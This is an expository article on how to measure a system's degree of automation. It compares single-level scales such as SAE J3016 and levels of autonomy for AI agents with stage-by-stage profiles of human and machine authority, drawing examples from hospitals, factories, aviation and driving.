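# Measuring how automated a system is: single scores and the task-by-task analysis of human and machine authority

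## Functions, stages, levels and authority

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. It rarely covers a whole job. An autopilot holds an aircraft's heading and height while the crew talks to air traffic control, and a washing machine runs its cycle after someone loads it. Since the 1950s, engineers and psychologists in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have looked for ways to measure how automated such mixed systems are, and many have wanted a single level or score.

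Two imaginary hospital systems show why that is hard. System A reads the bedside monitors, filters out meaningless alarms and diagnoses the patient's problem alone. Staff then choose the treatment and give it. System B helps staff sort the alarms but leaves the diagnosis to them. It then suggests a drug dose, and once staff have decided on the dose, it runs the infusion alone, starting the pump, holding the rate and stopping at the end. One could argue that A is more automated because it makes the diagnosis, which takes people years of training, or that B is more automated because only B gives a patient a drug without a person operating the controls.

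A function is a piece of work that a system must get done, such as detecting a fault or choosing a dose, whether a person or a machine does it. A task is a function as a particular person or machine carries it out in a particular situation, such as a night nurse setting the dose for one patient while another patient's alarm sounds. The standard definitions of automation apply to individual functions or tasks. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review of human-factors research, gives Charles Billings's definition as the widely accepted one. Billings defines automation as a process that controls a function or task without human intervention. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Automation* (2003), defines it as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. An infusion pump meets the FAA's definition because nurses once regulated the drip by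 hand. We can use either definition to decide whether a machine has automated a given function, but not to measure to what degree.

### Person or machine

An early and still much-cited way of dividing functions between people and machines came from air traffic control. Ten American psychologists led by Paul Fitts had to advise the government on which functions each should perform in a future control system. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) contains their answer, which later writers called the Fitts list. The psychologists concluded that people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. The machines of the day were better at responding quickly,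 applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, computing and other deductive reasoning, and doing many things at once.

Taken literally, the list is a rule for assigning each function to whichever of the human or the machine does it better, so that every function has exactly one owner. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task*, described this as the traditional, binary approach, in which either the human or the machine gets a task. System B's dosing function does not fit this approach. The machine works out a dose and staff decide whether to use it, so naming either one as the owner leaves out the other's part.

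The 1951 report is less crude than the list that people took from it. Fitts and colleagues set out four possible roles for the human operator: none, in a fully automatic system; monitoring the machines; performing certain critical functions; and primary control, with better displays and computers. They were especially doubtful about monitoring. They argued that people who sit inactive for long periods grow bored and inattentive, and that a controller who has to take over in an emergency needs to know what the traffic was doing shortly before it began. They proposed instead that people control the traffic and machines check the people, with equipment that made it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They noted that the railways had long left moving traffic to men while relying mainly on automatic machines to guard against collisions.

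That proposal already breaks the one-owner rule, because the controller and the machine share a function: the controller assigns the airspace, and the machine can block the assignment. The list is out of date in other ways too, as its compilers expected when they warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would build. Computers now routinely perceive patterns, for example. But moving an item from the human column to the machine column would not change the rule, and the list still could not record a shared function.

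### Between manual and automatic

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) presents a finer scale, with ten levels of automation. The report reviews the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and focuses mainly on people supervising partly autonomous machines. A level of automation is how much of one function, or one part of the work, the machine does, on a scale from manual to fully automatic. The table paraphrases the ten levels as restated in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) and reproduced by Gawron.

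| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking or ignoring the suggestion, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Carries it out after a limited time for a veto | Stopping it in time |
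| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the person | Finding out afterwards |
| 8 | Carries it out, and informs the person only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Carries it out, and informs the person only if it decides to | Whatever the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The middle levels of the scale are the most interesting, and a drug pump can illustrate them. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is falling and the pump's software calculates that the drug should run at 6 millilitres an hour instead of 4. At level 4, the screen shows the figure 6, and the nurse either sets the new rate or ignores it. At level 5, the screen also shows a button, and the pump changes the rate itself if the nurse presses it. If the nurse is busy with another patient, the rate stays at 4. At level 6, the screen counts down from, say, thirty seconds, and the rate goes up unless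 somebody cancels, so it rises to 6 if the nurse is busy. At level 7, the pump raises the rate at once and displays a message reporting the change. The nurse may be able to reverse the change but cannot prevent it.

The pump uses the same calculation and mechanism at levels 5 and 6, but if the person is absent or distracted, it takes no action at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. Level 7 removes the person's veto. Above level 7, the pump's actions stay the same, and the levels differ only in who controls the reporting.

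Gawron describes a shorter scale by Endsley and Kiris with much the same steps. It runs from fully manual work, through a system that suggests actions, one that acts with the person's agreement and one that acts unless the person vetoes it, to fully automatic work. The agreement between the two scales is some evidence that these steps mark real divisions in the work. The levels of the ten-level scale differ in several ways, though. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers, levels 5 and 6 in what a person must do for the action to go ahead, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person is told. Most people would accept the order of the levels, but nothing in the descriptions makes the steps equal in size.

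The scale is also narrow, because all ten levels concern one decision and its execution. In the hospital, System B would be at about level 5 for dosing, since it suggests a dose and then delivers what staff approve. System A would be at level 1, because staff choose the treatment and give it. System A diagnoses without help, which is the most impressive thing either system does, but this would not affect its level.

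### Stages and profiles

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the work before grading it. They proposed that automation can apply to four broad classes of function, which they called types and which many later writers call stages. A stage of automation is the part of the work that the machine takes over:

1. Information acquisition, which means gathering signals and settling which of them reach anyone. Filtering alarms belongs here.
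2. Information analysis, which means working out what the signals imply, as in a diagnosis.
3. Decision and action selection, which means choosing what to do, such as which drug to give and how much.
4. Action implementation, which means doing it. Running the pump is an example.

Each stage has its own continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can be at a different level on each. The ten-level scale then applies to the third stage, although levels 5 and above extend into the fourth because they also specify that the computer carries out the action.

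A system's profile is the list of its levels, one for each stage or function. A coarse scale is enough for the two hospitals: 0 (manual) if people do the work, 1 (low) if the machine helps and people finish it, and 2 (high) if the machine does it alone.

| Stage | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 2: filters alarms alone | 1: helps staff sort alarms |
| Analysing it | 2: diagnoses alone | 0: staff diagnose |
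| Selecting an action | 0: staff choose the treatment | 1: suggests a dose |
| Carrying it out | 0: staff give the treatment | 2: runs the infusion alone |

The profiles are A = (2, 2, 0, 0) and B = (1, 0, 1, 2). The more automated system is the one with the higher degree of automation, which ranks systems by how much they automate, taking stages and levels together. A is higher at the first two stages and B at the last two. Whether adding up the entries could show which system is more automated depends on what the numbers 0, 1 and 2 mean.

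Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model to designers who must decide which functions to automate and how far. Their main test for each choice was its effect on the people who work with the system, followed by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. They did not need a total score, because these tests apply to particular stages. For example, a hospital might accept a machine that makes occasional mistakes when sorting alarms but reject a pump with the same error rate.

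The four stages are also only one way to divide the work. Endsley and Kaber used a different set of four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Their scheme separates generating possible treatments from choosing one, while the stage model combines them. But it has no column for diagnosis, so System A's main achievement would have to go under monitoring. The same machine can therefore have two different profiles, both correct, so comparing systems by profile requires using the same columns for all of them.

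### Profiles on the factory floor

The idea of listing levels is older than any of these scales. In 1955 James Bright, a lecturer at Harvard's business school, presented a paper called "The Mechanization Profile" to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The full text is an appendix to TAB Engineers' *Conceptual Design of an Automated Longwall Mining System* (1974), a study for the US Bureau of Mines. Bright had spent a year studying about 15 plants with a reputation for automation, and became convinced that they were much less automatic than the popular press claimed.

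Bright distinguished 17 levels of mechanization. At the first four, from the bare hand to the hand-controlled power tool, a person controls the work. At levels 5 to 8 the control is mechanical. The machine repeats one action or a fixed sequence, an operator may control it from a distance, or the arrival of a workpiece starts it. At levels 9 to 11 the machine measures something, signals the result or records it, but people still have to respond. From level 12 the machine changes its own action according to a measurement, and at level 17 it anticipates what the work will require and adjusts beforehand. To draw a profile, Bright listed the operations of a production line in order across the top of a chart, marked the level of each, and joined the marks.

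The lines on Bright's charts jump up and down. One chart follows the production of a foam-rubber mattress in a kind of plant often called automatic. A conveyor pulled the moulds past a filling point and through the ovens, and output per operator in the moulding department had roughly quadrupled, but inspection and finishing still depended on simple handwork. Another chart shows a line that machined engine cylinder blocks, among the finest of its day. A programmed handling system moved the blocks between stations without any labour, but close to 50 men were still needed to operate, inspect and patrol the line, and they made most of the dimensional checks by hand. Bright saw automation arriving in separate parts of a long sequence of work, and he wrote in *Myths and Fallacies of Automation* (1957) that there is no automatic factory, only degrees of automation.

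Bright ended his 1955 paper with the hope that somebody might eventually quantify the profile, so as to relate productivity to the level and spread of mechanization and to compare whole industries in absolute terms. He warned, however, that a high level has no economic virtue in itself. In his example of unloading flour from a railway car, a machine could in principle position the car, connect the hose, choose the bin and test the samples, but the equipment would cost a great deal and save almost no labour. He also warned that a profile can dip to low levels while the operation as a whole remains quite automatic, because one simple fixed-cycle machine may link several operations.

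Nearly twenty years later, TAB Engineers used the chart for coal mining. They wanted to get people away from the coal face, where a cutting machine called a shearer travels along the seam. On their reading of Bright's scale, an operator no longer has to stand at the machine from level 7 upwards, so every operation below level 7 kept somebody in danger. Operators still inspected the shearer by eye, at level 1. Yet tests at some installations had used a radiation sensor that measured the coal left in the roof and adjusted the height of the cutting drum, at level 12, while the operator still controlled the travel speed. The engineers could use the list of levels to see which operations to work on next, which they could not have done with an average.

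Bright's columns are operations on a production line, and the 2000 model's columns are stages in handling information. The two have the same form and could be combined by giving each operation four entries, one for each stage. In a way, Bright's scale already includes stages as successive levels, since a machine at level 9 only measures and one at level 12 acts on the measurement.

### Automation, autonomy, capability, authority and responsibility

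People often use these words as if they meant the same thing, and arguments about levels go wrong when they do.

Automation, as defined above, is when a machine performs a function without human intervention. Autonomy is the extent to which a system can keep choosing its own course, without human direction, in conditions its designers did not specify. A pump that holds a fixed rate all night is highly automated but has almost no autonomy.

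Capability is what a system can do. Authority is the power and permission to decide, act, veto or take back control over a function. The pump has the same capability at levels 5, 6 and 7, since it can calculate the new rate and apply it at each one. The hospital changes only who may stop the pump and when, which is a change of authority. People and machines can divide authority in more ways than a ten-step scale can represent.

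Whoever is responsible for a function must answer for its outcome. Someone can be responsible for a function without having authority over it, or even being able to perform it. If System A makes a wrong diagnosis and a doctor treats the patient accordingly, the hospital may well hold the doctor accountable for a judgement the machine made alone.

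## One level for a whole system

The six levels of driving automation are probably the best-known attempt to describe a partly automated system with a single label. SAE International, an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers, has published them since 2014 in a standard called J3016. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), appeared in September. At Level 0 there is no driving automation. At Level 1 a feature supports the driver with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. At Levels 3 and 4 the automation drives under defined conditions, and only Level 3 needs a person as a backup. At Level 5 it drives in all conditions in which people can. SAE reworded these short descriptions in 2026 to make the differences clearer, and warned that they are not the definitions, which go function by function.

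### How a driving feature gets its level

J3016 covers operating a vehicle in traffic from moment to moment. In the previous edition, SAE International (2021) distinguished the levels by who controls steering and speed, who monitors the road and responds to events, who takes over when the automation cannot continue, and whether the automation works only in a limited operational design domain, meaning the conditions its makers designed it for.

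| Level | Steering and speed | Monitoring the road | Taking over | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

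Adaptive cruise control, which manages the car's speed while the driver steers, is Level 1. A motorway feature that also steers is Level 2, and the driver must keep watching because the system cannot recognise some events. With a Level 3 feature for traffic jams, the person may stop supervising but must respond when the car signals for help or when something obvious breaks, such as the suspension. At Level 4, nobody has to respond. If the person is asleep when the motorway ends, the system brings the car to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, switching on the hazard lights and calling for help.

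The steps between levels therefore differ in kind. From Level 2 to Level 3 the machine takes over monitoring, and from Level 3 to Level 4 it takes over the handling of failures. From Level 4 to Level 5 it takes over no further function, and only the range of conditions widens. SAE acknowledged in 2021 that roles and conditions are separate, and that it had combined them into one scale for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 must include both its level and its operational design domain.

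SAE assigns levels by matching a feature to a definition, not by counting automated functions. A count would give the same results for the six levels in J3016. If automating steering, speed, monitoring and taking over each earned one point, and working in all conditions earned one more, the totals would be 0 to 5. But this works only because the levels automate functions in one fixed order. A car could instead leave steering and speed to the driver, while the machine constantly monitors the road and stops the car if the driver collapses. This car would also score 2, although it divides the work almost in the opposite way to a Level 2 feature. SAE has no level for it because it fits none of the definitions.

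Observing the car does not reveal a feature's level either, because the manufacturer assigns the level according to how it designed the feature and what it tells users to do. Two features could behave identically on every trip and still have different levels, if one maker requires the driver to watch the road and the other does not. The driver's actual behaviour does not change the level, because under SAE's definitions a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash in October 2025 in which a Changan car in driving-assist mode hit a stalled trailer on an expressway, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and investigators mainly blamed over-reliance and distraction.

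### What the driving levels leave out

SAE gives levels to features, so one car may have features at several levels. In SAE's example, a car offers cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4, and the owner can also drive it with everything switched off. The level at any moment is that of the feature in use. In everyday language, people often apply a level to the whole car, as in the headline of Božović's *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation* (2026).

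Carmakers have also invented levels in between. CollisionWeek's *Hyundai Motor Group Sets 2028 Production Target for Level 2+ Automation* (2026) reports that Hyundai plans "Level 2+" systems for the first half of 2028 and "Level 2++" systems for the second half. City News Service mentions "L2.9" as a Chinese marketing label. In an interview with SAE's magazine *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2021), one of the people behind J3016 insisted that there is no Level 2-Plus or any other in-between level. Under J3016's definitions, a driver either has to supervise the feature or does not, so a fraction of a level has no meaning. Carmakers presumably use the plus signs to advertise that a feature is more capable because it can handle more situations.

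SAE's levels exclude automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and lane-keeping assistance because they act only for a moment and do not change the driver's role, although SAE accepts that they perform automated functions. Its consumer chart, SAE International (2021), puts features limited to warnings and momentary assistance at Level 0. A car that can brake by itself to avoid a child therefore has the same level as a car without electronics, as long as the driver does the rest. Emergency braking is close to the arrangement that Fitts and colleagues recommended for air traffic control, in which a person does the work and a machine guards against collisions. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, wondered how well a scale with this gap could serve designers and regulators, since the excluded systems intervene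 in steering and speed control, which the scale is about.

J3016 also leaves out the choice of destination, route and time of travel. A company that runs driverless taxis may automate all three, but the taxis' level stays the same.

The right to take back control changes with the level, though the table's four columns do not show it. A feature at Level 1, 2 or 3 has to disengage immediately when the person asks, but a system at Level 4 or 5 may delay. SAE gives the example of cars travelling in a convoy with gaps too small for human drivers, where the system may steer the car out of the convoy before handing over. Someone who knows only that Level 4 needs no backup driver would not expect this change of authority.

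### Levels for AI agents

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take actions, such as browsing the web or sending a message. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as how far the agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and may be another AI agent.

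They illustrated all five levels with the same model, tools and request, which was to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code on demand | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and the results, and takes over at any time |
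| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice on the way | Pauses the work and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Supplies what is missing, and approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Reads the activity log, or shuts the agent down |

The levels describe authority, not capability, because the model and tools are the same at every level. A developer could make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Feng and colleagues also separated autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but high autonomy if it calculates all day without supervision.

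An agent that handles someone's e-mail might sort incoming messages alone, draft replies that go out only when the user approves them, and be forbidden to pay bills. These three functions would be rated differently. The user is an observer when the agent sorts messages and an approver when it drafts replies, or something closer to a collaborator if she can rewrite the drafts. Paying bills falls below the bottom of the scale, because even a Level 1 agent acts when the user calls on it, and this one must refuse.

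The best single label is Level 4. Feng and colleagues describe a Level 4 agent as one that works alone but seeks approval for consequential actions, which the user can list in advance. That fits the sorting and the replies but not the bills, because a Level 4 user could approve a payment and here nobody can. Feng and colleagues could answer that the ban restricts the agent's tools and so its agency, which they do not include in the level. That is fair, but it means two Level 4 mail agents could differ in whether they can make payments.

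Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would partly deal with this. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, for a stated model, set of tools and environment. A developer who added a payment tool would have to renew the certificate. The level would then come with a specification, much as an SAE level needs an operational design domain.

Their proposed test for assigning levels is less convincing. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is at Level 5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on, until it succeeds. The test finds the least help the agent needs to do the work, which depends heavily on its capability and on how hard the tasks are. A weak agent that its developer runs without supervision could be rated Level 1, and a model upgrade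 could raise its rating even if nobody had given it new permissions. The test therefore fails to separate an agent's capability from the permission it has been given, which Feng and colleagues had set out to do.

### Ships, aircraft and surgical robots

Other industries have similar scales, but they rate objects of very different sizes. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, used four degrees of autonomy in a review of its treaties that it finished in 2021. They were a crewed ship with automated processes and decision support, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, a remotely controlled ship without them, and a fully autonomous ship. These degrees rate the whole ship, although the organization noted that one ship might operate at several degrees during a voyage. They also combine how the ship is controlled with whether anyone is aboard,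 which is the only difference between the second and third degrees. The scale has no obvious place for a ship that steers itself while engineers tend the engines by hand.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguished AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and advanced automation. Each label applies to an AI-based system, which may be only one of many systems on an aircraft, so applying it is much closer to rating a single function than to rating the whole aircraft.

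In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels for rating surgical robots in the journal *Science Robotics*, from no autonomy to full automation. At Level 2, the robot performs a particular task, such as suturing, after the surgeon starts it. At Level 3, it proposes ways of doing the task and the surgeon chooses among them. A robot that sutures perfectly without help could therefore be at Level 2 while the surgeon does the rest of the operation, and the rating would not show which task the robot had automated.

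### What a single level assumes

Giving a whole system one level assumes three things. First, the arrangements grouped under a level occur together, so that knowing who steers also tells us who monitors the road. Second, systems at the same level are alike in the ways that matter for the purpose at hand. Third, a higher number means more automation.

J3016 groups four factors into six levels. The machine can control steering, speed, both or neither, which the standard treats as three options (neither, one or both). Either the human or the machine can monitor, either can take over, and there are two kinds of conditions. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, of which the standard names six. Some of the other 18 make no sense, but a car that a human drives while a machine monitors does. The grouping works for driving features largely because a manufacturer designs each feature as a package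 and tells the driver which tasks to do.

A working group reporting to the FAA studied how airlines use flight automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning quote its 2013 findings. Several airlines had begun with a policy that defined levels of automation as a simple, rigid hierarchy. After some use, some of them concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Besides the autopilot, a modern airliner has a flight director, which shows the pilot where to steer, an autothrottle, which sets engine power, and a flight management system, which works out the route, among other things. Pilots can select all four independently. If each were simply on or off, there would be 16 combinations, and a hierarchy that adds one feature at a time would include only five of them. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suits the situation. This is good evidence against grouping functions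 into levels, because these airlines had trained crews to use levels and then found them unworkable.

A level's definition can also assign every function to someone without making the assignments workable together. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM* by researchers who study automation in aviation and military operations, makes this case against Level 2. The machine controls steering and speed because engineers know how to automate them, and the driver is left to watch, judge when the automation cannot handle a situation, and take over at once. The article compares the driver to someone whose teammate alone has read the instructions, who may have to finish the job without notice, and who will get all the blame if it goes wrong. It concludes that fatal accidents with such cars were foreseeable. Experiments are needed to establish whether these particular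 duties are too hard for drivers, but the conceptual point does not depend on the results.

Whether two systems at the same level are alike depends on what one wants to know. According to SAE, Level 4 vehicles have existed for decades as airport shuttles that run on a fixed, enclosed course. A driverless taxi in city traffic may also be Level 4. The two are alike for a passenger who wants to know whether she may fall asleep, but they have very little in common for an engineer or a safety inspector. Feng and colleagues argue that agents at different levels can also pose similar risks, as when a Level 5 agent can earn money on its own and a Level 4 agent can do so once a user clicks to approve.

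Christopher Miller's commentary *The Risks of Discretization* (2018) discusses this kind of loss, which occurs when a scale divides a wide range of possible arrangements into a few levels. Suppose two e-mail filters remove suspected spam without asking and report what they removed only on request. Both are at level 8 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, even if one deletes the messages permanently and the other keeps them for thirty days. Only the second filter would let the user recover a job offer mistaken for spam.

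The filter example also shows a problem with the order of the levels. Suppose a third filter, at level 6, displays each suspect message for ten seconds and then deletes it permanently unless the user objects. A fourth, at level 7, moves the message to a spam folder at once, notifies the user and keeps it for thirty days. The scale ranks the fourth filter as more automated and as leaving the user less power. But a user who is away when messages arrive can still recover them from the fourth filter's spam folder, while the third filter will have deleted them permanently. The order of the ten levels makes sense if we consider only what happens before the machine acts, but it can reverse if we also consider the user's power to undo the action.

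A single scale suits driving better. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership's *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* states that higher driving levels include the functional capabilities of lower ones and that each step reduces the driver's role. The six allocations in the table fit this description, because each step gives the machine something and takes nothing back. Even so, SAE states in a section heading of its 2021 edition that level assignments are "Nominal, Rather than Ordinal, and are Never Fractional". Nominal labels name kinds, as blood groups do, while ordinal labels rank things. SAE therefore rules out averaging the levels of a fleet of cars or reporting that a car has advanced by half a level.

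One pilot flies by hand with the autothrottle on, and another uses the autopilot but sets the power manually. As with the two hospital systems, we can't even rank one cockpit as more automated than the other.

One group of oil-drilling engineers rejected levels as a design tool. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, where Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said that a technical section on drilling automation had spent five or six meetings reviewing Sheridan and Verplank's levels and those of Endsley and Kaber. Chapman asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful, and nobody did. Jamieson, who was there, was surprised and asked whether he had understood correctly. Chapman replied that the engineers considered levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling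 automation. This is an account of one session by two critics of levels, and it does not show which premise failed. But the engineers had a real design problem and had spent several meetings considering the idea.

One response is to use several scales, one for each stage or function, as Parasuraman and colleagues did. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the more closely the scales follow a particular system, the less they offer the general predictions designers hoped to get from levels, because the result increasingly describes only that system.

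### Levels as a shared vocabulary

Defenders of levels mostly reply that people need some common way to talk about automation. One defender is David Kaber, whose 2018 paper prompted Jamieson and Skraaning's response. According to them, he concedes that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results and wants finer-grained models, but he finds levels handy and thinks they are the best that human-factors researchers can currently offer designers. He would not discard them without a replacement, and he cites SAE's adoption of levels as a sign that they are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep a poor theory, and that SAE's scale is a simplification that interested parties agreed on. The second point weakens Kaber's case less than it seems to, because a common vocabulary has to be something people agree on. Endsley also contributed to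 this debate with *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018).

SAE's own aims are close to this. In 2021 it listed four: to clarify the driver's role, settle questions of scope in laws and standards, provide a framework for specifications, and give people a stable shorthand. It added that J3016 is not a specification and imposes no requirements, and in the 2026 edition it states that J3016 is not a safety standard. SAE took most of the levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth. The levels have since spread well beyond SAE. The International Organization for Standardization worked on the 2021 edition and publishes an equivalent text.

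Regulators can use such labels to assign legal responsibility without assuming that the levels are equally spaced or even ordered. They need only a clear line between features that a driver must supervise and features that drive by themselves, which J3016 draws between Levels 2 and 3. City News Service reports that China has issued two mandatory standards, one for Level 2 driving assistance and one for Levels 3 and 4. Carmakers used to escape blame by arguing that the feature was only an assistant and the driver had failed to pay attention, but under the new rules they will bear some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4. However, because the manufacturer assigns the level, it has some control over which side of the line its product falls on.

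Even the vocabulary for driving automation has had to be revised repeatedly. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) describes a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 as that year's main change, and the new descriptions of 2026 were another attempt to prevent misunderstanding. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, treat the standard's history as a form of learning, in which the standard changed as its users understood their subject better.

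There is no common vocabulary yet for describing how automated AI agents are. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-level scale, inspired by SAE's levels, for agents that operate a computer. It assigns levels to tasks, not to agents. Of its 416 test tasks, 25 are at Level 1, where the agent only executes single commands such as clicks; 234 are at Level 2; 115 are at Level 3; and 42 are at Level 4, where the agent coordinates a whole workflow across several applications. At Level 5, for which there are no test tasks, the agent anticipates what the user needs and acts without instructions.

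*OS-MAP* uses the same level numbers as Feng and colleagues but gives them different meanings. At Level 3 in *OS-MAP* the user no longer has to monitor or intervene while the agent works, whereas at Level 3 in Feng and colleagues' scheme the agent keeps consulting the user. A company that advertised a "Level 3 agent" would therefore tell its customers very little unless it also named the scale. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent" either, and organised their survey of evaluation methods around five dimensions, only one of which is autonomy.

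Sheridan, who devised the original ten levels with Verplank, agrees with the drilling engineers about design. *Unsafe At Any Level* quotes his 2018 contribution to the debate over Kaber's paper, where he said he never intended levels of automation as "a prescription for designing automation". He also gave the driving categories, as the US road-safety regulator had adopted them, as a key example of levels that do not suit their context.

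## When systems can be ranked and when levels can be added

Grading each stage separately avoids forcing a whole system into one level, but people will still ask which of two systems is more automated. Sometimes we can tell from the profiles without any arithmetic. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. Suppose the hospital with System B, whose profile is (1, 0, 1, 2), adds software that diagnoses patients alone and changes nothing else. The new profile, (1, 2, 1, 2), dominates the old one, and the hospital has clearly become more automated. Neither System A, at (2, 2, 0, 0), nor the original System B dominates the other, because A is higher at the first two stages and B is higher at the last two.

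*Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) describes two versions of a real system that dominance can rank. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Normally a pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, but Airbus developed a mode in which the autopilot flies it. On a scale that Save helped to develop for a European air-traffic research programme, selecting the action is at the same level in both versions, since TCAS chooses the manoeuvre either way. Carrying it out rises from level 2 to level 6, where the top level is 8. The newer version is therefore more automated but not fully automatic, since the crew still has to monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot.

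### Three postulates and four cases

Human-factors researchers needed a rule for harder comparisons when they pooled 18 experiments to find out how more automation affects people's performance. Each experiment had compared at least two forms of automation, and the researchers ranked these by degree of automation. They used three postulates, which apply when everything else is equal:

1. A higher level is more automation.
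2. A later stage is more automation.
3. As a consequence, higher levels together with automation at more stages are more automation.

They then distinguished four kinds of comparison, which the table illustrates with simple pieces of hospital software.

| Case | First system | Second system | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the level differs | Helps staff diagnose (0, 1, 0, 0) | Diagnoses alone (0, 2, 0, 0) | Second |
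| 2. Only the stage differs | Helps staff diagnose (0, 1, 0, 0) | Suggests a drug (0, 0, 1, 0) | Second |
| 3. The later stage has the higher level | Helps staff diagnose (0, 1, 0, 0) | Chooses the drug alone (0, 0, 2, 0) | Second |
| 4. The earlier stage has the higher level | Diagnoses alone (0, 2, 0, 0) | Suggests a drug (0, 0, 1, 0) | No answer |

In Case 4 the first postulate favours the software that diagnoses, and the second favours the software that suggests a drug. Neither postulate gives an amount, so we cannot tell which outweighs the other. We would need to know, for example, how many levels of diagnosing are equivalent to one level of choosing. The researchers concluded that this would require interval or ratio scales for both stages and levels, so that differences or ratios between the numbers would be meaningful. They had no confidence that anyone had built such scales or could.

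None of the 18 experiments included a Case 4 comparison, so the researchers could leave the problem unsolved, but it is harder to avoid outside the laboratory. In the sample of automated functions that Save's project examined, air traffic control tools mostly gathered and analysed information, while aircraft automation mostly carried out actions. Save considers people who conclude from this that aircraft are more automated only partly right, because a pilot's work contains more action to automate, while a controller mainly monitors, plans and communicates. The aircraft systems also had some functions for gathering and analysing information, but these were generally less sophisticated than the controllers' tools.

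### Whether a later stage is more automation

The researchers based their ranking on dominance. The first postulate follows from it, because (0, 2, 0, 0) dominates (0, 1, 0, 0). Whether the second also follows depends on the earlier stages. In the experiments they reviewed, automation of a later stage was typically added to automation of the earlier ones. For example, a system that helps with diagnosis might gain a function that suggests drugs, changing its profile from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 0). The new profile dominates the old one, so no further postulate is needed.

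In Case 2, however, the second system automates a later stage *instead of* an earlier one. Each profile is higher than the other at one stage, so dominance gives no ranking. The same is true of Case 3 as given in the table. To rank either pair, we have to assume that automating the choice of a drug counts for more than automating the diagnosis to the same level.

A reasonable argument for this assumption is that when a machine acts at a later stage, fewer people can catch an error before it takes effect. If software makes a mistake in a diagnosis, the doctor who chooses the treatment may notice, but if a pump delivers the wrong amount of a drug, the drug is already in the patient.

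But this argument is about consequences. Under the definitions by Billings and the FAA, whether a machine has automated a function doesn't depend on where that function comes in a sequence. A washing machine acts without human help but analyses very little. Under the second postulate, it is more automated than a program that reads X-rays without human help, as long as the two are at the same level for their respective stages. Someone interested in physical risk might accept this ranking, but someone interested in how much expert judgement machines have taken over would probably reverse it. The second postulate is therefore a further assumption, and its plausibility depends on why we want to compare the systems.

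### How often dominance gives no answer

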